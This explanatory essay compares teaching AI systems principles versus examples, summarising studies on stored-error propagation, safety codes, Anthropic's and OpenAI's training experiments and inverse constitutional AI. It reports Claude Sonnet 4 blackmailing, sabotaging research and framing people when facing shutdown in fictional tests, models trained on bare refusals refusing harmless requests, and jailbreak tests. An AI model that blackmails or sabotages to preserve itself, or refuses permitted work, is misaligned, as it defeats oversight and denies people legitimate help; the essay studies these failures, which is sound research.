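Experiments with other kinds of agent show that stored errors spread. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent that saved its own outputs and reused them as examples performed worse than a version whose stored outputs the researchers had replaced with correct ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an error influences later behaviour, from reproduction, in which that influence enters a new general lesson the agent draws from its experience. A hybrid that periodically relearned a principle from its case base would be vulnerable to both, although the paper does not treat growth of the error as inevitable.

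Yao and colleagues tested a setup closer to the pipeline by corrupting a store of past decisions. DeepSeek's decisions shifted toward the errors by about 18 points when a random quarter of the verdicts were wrong, and by about 40 points when the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest. Stored guesses would be more like the second condition, because the system falls back only where it has no suitable case, and its guess then becomes the nearest precedent for every similar situation that follows.

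In a supplementary analysis, asking a model to decide each retrieved case again before using it removed most of this shift. On the measure planned in advance, the reduction was only 31 to 50 per cent against a goal of 70, because the checking model made errors of its own. Rechecking would probably help even less with stored guesses, because their errors would come from misreading the constitution, and a similar model might well misread it in the same way.

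A safer system would store the description of the new situation without a verdict and send it to the reviewers who judge cases. This fits Feng and colleagues' plan for questions without precedents. Until a reviewer judges it, the next refusal of the same kind goes back to the constitution. If the two answers differ, the reviewers know which situation to look at first.

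## Principles against examples in language models: the measurements

Experiments on whether a language model learns more from principles or from examples seem to conflict. Jin and colleagues found that illustrative cases made models safer than detailed rules did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports that 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems made no consistent difference to how a model acted in realistic tasks.

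Most of the conflict disappears once three comparisons are kept apart. Suppose the medication robot's designers want it to notify the doctor when a patient refuses the antibiotic that would protect her husband. They have three choices to make:

- *Rule or case.* They can give the model the rule "report refusals that endanger others", or a similar refusal that somebody has already judged.
- *Reason or bare verdict.* The judged refusal can say only "notify", or it can add that the husband never agreed to the risk.
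- *Training or run-time fallback.* They can train the model on this material in advance, or have it look the material up when a patient refuses.

Most of the experiments changed more than one of these at once.

### A long safety code against a short one with cases

Jin and colleagues compared rules and cases as prompts. In one condition, the model received only the user's request. In another, the prompt also contained a long safety code covering twelve kinds of hazardous content and told the model to cite the relevant parts before answering. The last condition replaced the long code with a much shorter one plus illustrative cases.

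The researchers sent each model 313 harmful requests. Another language model scored the replies, with higher scores for more useful help with the request.

| Model | Request only | Long code | Short code and cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The cases did best with all three models, but the differences for the LLaMA models were very small. LLaMA-3-8B's compliance rates work out to about two of the 313 requests with no extra prompt, eight with the long code and one with the cases. Only Deepthought-8B had much room to improve, and the long code gave it most of the improvement that the cases did.

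When the researchers disguised the requests using two jailbreaking methods, the cases again did better than the long code with every model. But both prompts made LLaMA-3-8B much less robust than with no extra prompt.

One published example suggests how a long code can backfire. Asked about the assassination techniques of professional hitmen, LLaMA-3-8B refused immediately when it had no extra prompt. With the long code, it classified the question under none of the listed hazards and gave an answer that it introduced as "informative and educational". The code lists violent crime as a hazard but makes an exception for educational discussion, which the model may have applied too broadly.

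The long code also caused errors in the other direction, making all three models less helpful on safe requests. The researchers suggest that it drew the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

This is reasonable evidence against giving a small model a long list of rules. It is much weaker evidence for using cases, because the prompt with the cases also had a short code and told the model to reflect on social norms and the law, while the other prompt told it to cite clauses. Without a condition that used the short code alone, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the cases and how much from having fewer rules. Blass and Forbus had a cleaner comparison in their court-case experiment, since they used the same generalizations as rules and as analogies. The models are also small and date from 2024, and a current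 model might follow a long code more accurately.

### The same verdict with and without reasons

Jin and colleagues also trained two of the models on 500 harmful requests. In one version of the training data, every response was the same one-sentence refusal. In the other versions, an analysis based on either the detailed code or the short code with cases came before the refusal. The table gives harmfulness scores for the trained models when they received only the request.

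| Model | Untrained | Bare refusals | Reasons from the detailed code | Reasons from the short code and cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 0.00 | 2.12 | 0.32 |

On this measure bare refusals look best, and they also did best in most of the jailbreak tests. But the models trained on them began to refuse harmless requests indiscriminately, because every request in the training data was harmful and "refuse everything" fit all 500 examples. As before, many principles fit the same cases, and here the models learned something close to the most general one.

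Including reasons in refusals can help a model learn which requests to refuse. One training request was for an untraceable poison. A bare refusal does not indicate what was wrong with the request, whereas the version with reasons mentions that somebody could use the poison to hurt people. A model that learns to look for such a danger should be less likely to refuse a question about cutting jobs. Training on the short code with cases reduced helpfulness less than training on bare refusals did, but the share of 250 safe requests that LLaMA-3-8B answered still fell from 88.0 to 85.2 per cent.

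The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for each. Complying with a harmful request scored −1, refusing without reasons 0, and refusing with any reasons 1. A penalty also kept the model close to its original behaviour. After this training, LLaMA-3-8B answered 89.1 per cent of the safe requests and became harder to jailbreak. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasons, so either the models' reasons were already adequate or the penalty accounted for much of the result. The researchers did not run this training with the long code, so it adds nothing to the comparison between rules and cases.

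Kutasov and colleagues provide stronger evidence on reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goals by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over the three. They then had Claude generate thousands of similar situations and trained the model on transcripts in which it behaved well.

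| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
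| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The important comparison is between the second and third rows. In both sets of transcripts, the model declines to do the unethical thing. To get more reasoning, the team added instructions while generating the transcripts, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, then removed the instructions before training. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the quantity of data does not explain the gap.

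However, the verdicts differed slightly. An instruction to be transparent changes what a model does as well as how it explains itself. In one transcript, the model documents an unfair test that could lead to its replacement and raises the problem through proper channels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from demonstrations of better conduct. The plain transcripts also contained some analysis, so the experiment compares larger and smaller amounts of ethical reasoning.

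The advice data resembled the test less closely. In it, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get around some oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the results of training on about 85 million tokens of situations that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which is better evidence that the training generalizes than results on the three test situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anybody but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike those. That comparison is only suggestive, since the two models differ in many other ways.

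After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in view. As the last row of the table shows, misbehaviour was 19 per cent without this rewrite, hardly better than with no extra training, even though the drafting instructions had already asked for answers in line with the constitution.

The finding is therefore closer to "examples with good reasons work better than examples with poor ones" than to "rules work better than cases", and it is compatible with what Jin and colleagues found. The training items are themselves cases with reasons attached, and a written constitution shaped the reasons. They are not cases in the full sense, however, because a model supplied the judgments and people wrote only the constitution.

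The figures come from tests that Anthropic designed and ran on its own models, and its team warns that other companies' models may respond differently. The team had turned off the models' private reasoning, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the reply. Training on better explanations improved behaviour, but this does not establish that the model decides for the reasons it gives.

### Pretraining habits, the fallback nobody wrote

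Kutasov and colleagues also hypothesize that Claude misbehaved because it reverted to habits from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text, before it learns to behave as an assistant. They think this happens when a situation lies outside the later training. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to act with. Faced with an inbox and a threat of being shut down, the model may have continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a drama and done what AI systems do in such stories.

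If this is right, a hybrid system has a third fallback after its cases and its constitution, which is the text its language model was trained on. Suppose neither the cases nor the constitution mentions risks to anyone except the patient. The model will still produce a verdict about the antibiotic, based on what it has learned about nurses, infections and households. That verdict may well be right, since ordinary text contains a lot of sensible material about contagion. But the system will probably log some principle in the constitution as the source, and nobody will see that the constitution didn't cover the question. The contradictions that Zhang and colleagues found in constitutions also let the training text determine the verdict.

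These habits are part of the model's inductive bias. Nobody can state a language model's bias in a sentence or two, as one can with GenEth's.

There is some evidence for the hypothesis. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had some other name than when its name was Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had attached good behaviour to a particular character. It still misbehaved often under its own name. The team also trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with the constitution. None of the stories targeted the tested situations, but misbehaviour fell significantly. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. (That figure covers blackmail alone, so it isn't comparable with the averages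 in the table.)

The hypothesis predicts this result, but a treatment can work without acting on the original cause. A better test would include stories about AI systems that behave badly. If models copy what they have read, those stories should make the models behave worse.

OpenAI researchers ran that test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Between pretraining and the later stages of training, they trained two copies on about 340 million tokens of documents. The documents for one copy showed AI systems doing the right thing when faced with a choice, and those for the other showed them doing the wrong thing. A third copy got neither set. The researchers then trained all three on mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training.

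The effects were clearest on tests that resembled the training material. On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. In more realistic conversations, the two trained copies mostly had similar results, and both did as well as the untreated copy or better. When the three copies acted as agents, their averages did not differ significantly.

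Documents about badly behaved AI systems did not generally make the model behave badly, and sometimes they made it behave better. This is evidence against the simplest version of the pretraining hypothesis, in which models imitate the characters in their training documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent and so helped the model learn good behaviour later.

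The conflict with Anthropic's results is smaller than it looks. The two companies' most similar test was blackmail. It was one of only two conversational tests where the good and bad documents had clearly different effects, and the good documents did better on it. The later training also differed. Anthropic found that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but it chose tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics.

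The content of the documents may matter most. OpenAI's documents explained why the AI made its choice, so including reasons evidently does not guarantee a positive result. But the documents were separate stories that were not based on a shared document of principles. OpenAI notes that it did not try teaching knowledge of a model's specification or demonstrating reasoning about it, and that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Its negative result therefore applies to one kind of story and is not evidence that teaching principles fails.

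Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested one of the missing variants in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This is the version-space problem in a language model, and the principles taught beforehand affect which interpretation of the examples the model learns.

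The explanations seem to account for much of this effect. *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, from The Decoder, reports that the documents had to present a behaviour as a consequence of a value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough. Specifications that explained the values behind their rules also generalised better than plain lists of rules, which suggests that a rule without an explanation can be nearly as uninformative as a verdict without one.

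### Principles extracted from people's choices

In the experiments so far, people wrote the principles in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) learns them from judgments instead, which makes it the language-model counterpart of GenEth. It starts with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. A language model proposes principles that could explain each choice. The program groups near-duplicates, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each principle predicts the recorded choices. The best ones become a short constitution, which a language model uses to judge new pairs.

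In the most useful test, the researchers derived a constitution from 65 preferences and checked it on 65 others. On ordinary preferences, GPT-4o did about as well without the constitution as with it, since it already favoured the kind of answer people liked. The researchers then reversed every preference, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27 per cent of the reversed choices on its own, but with 66 per cent when it had a constitution derived from reversed preferences.

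The constitution clearly carried information from the examples to new pairs. But on the reversed test, a program that always chose the opposite of GPT-4o's own answer would have agreed about 73 per cent of the time. The 66 per cent agreement shows that principles can move a model away from its default answers, but it is little evidence of whether they capture a subtle standard.

Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model, a program that learns to score answers directly from the choices, without written principles. With so few examples, it adapted less well than the constitution. This supports the Andersons' view that a readable principle is a good way to learn from scarce judgments. Findeis and colleagues add that a reward model with plenty of data might do better.

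Another advantage of a readable constitution is that people can find faults in it. One principle, which favoured answers laid out as numbered lists, predicted 73 per cent of the choices it applied to in one dataset. A designer who thinks this is a poor reason to prefer an answer can delete the principle. Removing its effect from thousands of separate preferences is much harder. Still, a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them.

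*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One chatbot replies that it doesn't speak that language and asks for English. The other gives a longer reply and asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer reply, so a program given only the choice might learn to prefer detail. But the annotator wrote that the short reply sounded snarky and dismissive.

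The team therefore built a constitution from annotators' explanations, and added principles from a survey in which people described the values they wanted AI systems to follow. The survey filled a gap in the explanations, of which only 2.5 per cent mentioned safety and 0.7 per cent fairness, compared with 10.7 and 11.5 per cent of the survey responses. Chatbots already behave acceptably on these matters in ordinary use, so they rarely come up when annotators compare everyday answers. A case base built from everyday refusals would leave out the case of the husband's infection for a similar reason.

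Most of the evaluation concerned which constitution people liked. Of 51 participants, 41 preferred the new one to a constitution learned from choices alone. In a more informative test, the researchers trained a small model on each constitution and sent both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of replies from the model whose constitution came only from choices, and in 11 per cent of replies from the other.

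These prompts were quite unlike the everyday comparisons behind the first constitution, so this is one of the few tests here of how well principles work on unfamiliar cases. The result suggests that values people state directly can cover dangers that an induced principle misses. However, the researchers classified the replies themselves and used a single small model. They also added the explanations and the survey values at the same time, so the result does not separate the effect of reasons from the effect of a new source of principles.

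### How much of the verdict comes from the reader

An induced constitution still needs a method for applying it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the method matters by comparing two, using three sets of preferences and six arrangements of language models. In the first method, a model decided which answer each principle favoured, or that the principle did not apply, and these votes were combined by simple majority. In the second, a language model read the whole constitution and chose an answer directly.

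With principles learned in the original way, the language model matched 64.5 per cent of held-out choices and the majority vote matched 60.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two methods agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Both used the same written principles, so the constitution alone did not determine the choice in the other 27 per cent of cases.

The researchers think the language model's small advantage came partly from its own preferences. When principles conflict, are vague or don't quite fit the case, the model can fall back on a consideration that nobody wrote down. A designer would see 64.5 per cent accuracy "under the constitution", although some of that accuracy comes from this unstated fallback.

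Improving the principles reduced the problem. The team discarded weak candidates early and rewrote middling ones after checking examples where they had succeeded and failed, much as an ethicist corrects GenEth with a new case. The majority vote rose to 64.6 per cent, close to the language model's 65.5, and agreement between the two rose to 78 per cent.

Models also interpreted individual principles inconsistently. When two different models both classified a principle as applicable, they matched on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of the same model matched about 80 per cent of the time. Different models also disagreed on whether a principle applied in about one comparison in six. GenEth's clauses avoid this problem because the same scores always produce the same ranking, though people may disagree about the scores.

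A hybrid that falls back on principles at run time may correctly detect that no case fits, then get a different verdict from the same principle depending on which model applies it. Clifford and colleagues suggest treating such instability as a sign that the principle needs work, and passing the affected examples to people.

### Training a principle in or looking it up

Most of these results come from training, but a case-first hybrid falls back to principles at run time, so a designer can't simply apply the figures to it.

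Jin and colleagues come closest to comparing prompting with training, since they used similar material in both. Training reduced helpfulness on safe requests much less than prompting did. Under jailbreak attacks, LLaMA-3-8B was safer after training than with the prompts, but Deepthought-8B was safer with the prompts. This held for both the codes and the cases.

Training can improve the habits a model relies on when nothing else covers the situation. But it leaves less to inspect, as with Delphi, whereas a hospital can read a written principle and quickly change it.

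Knowing a principle does not guarantee following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. Yet after this training, models still gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own.

Designers could combine the two methods by training the model on the constitution to improve its unstated fallback and having it consult the text when no case matches, so that people can check the principle the model cites.

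None of these experiments tested the switch from cases to principles. Jin and colleagues supplied their codes or cases with every request, and the other teams either trained on the material or applied the principles to every comparison. A direct test could start by leaving every refusal that endangers a third party out of the case base, as in the trigger test suggested earlier. People would judge those refusals separately, and the same model would then decide them with the nearest remaining cases, with the constitution, with the full hybrid, and with no help. The last condition is essential because it would show whether the constitution changed the verdict. If the unaided model notified the doctor about the antibiotic just as often, the verdict could not be credited to the constitution, even if the right principle appeared in the robot's log every time.
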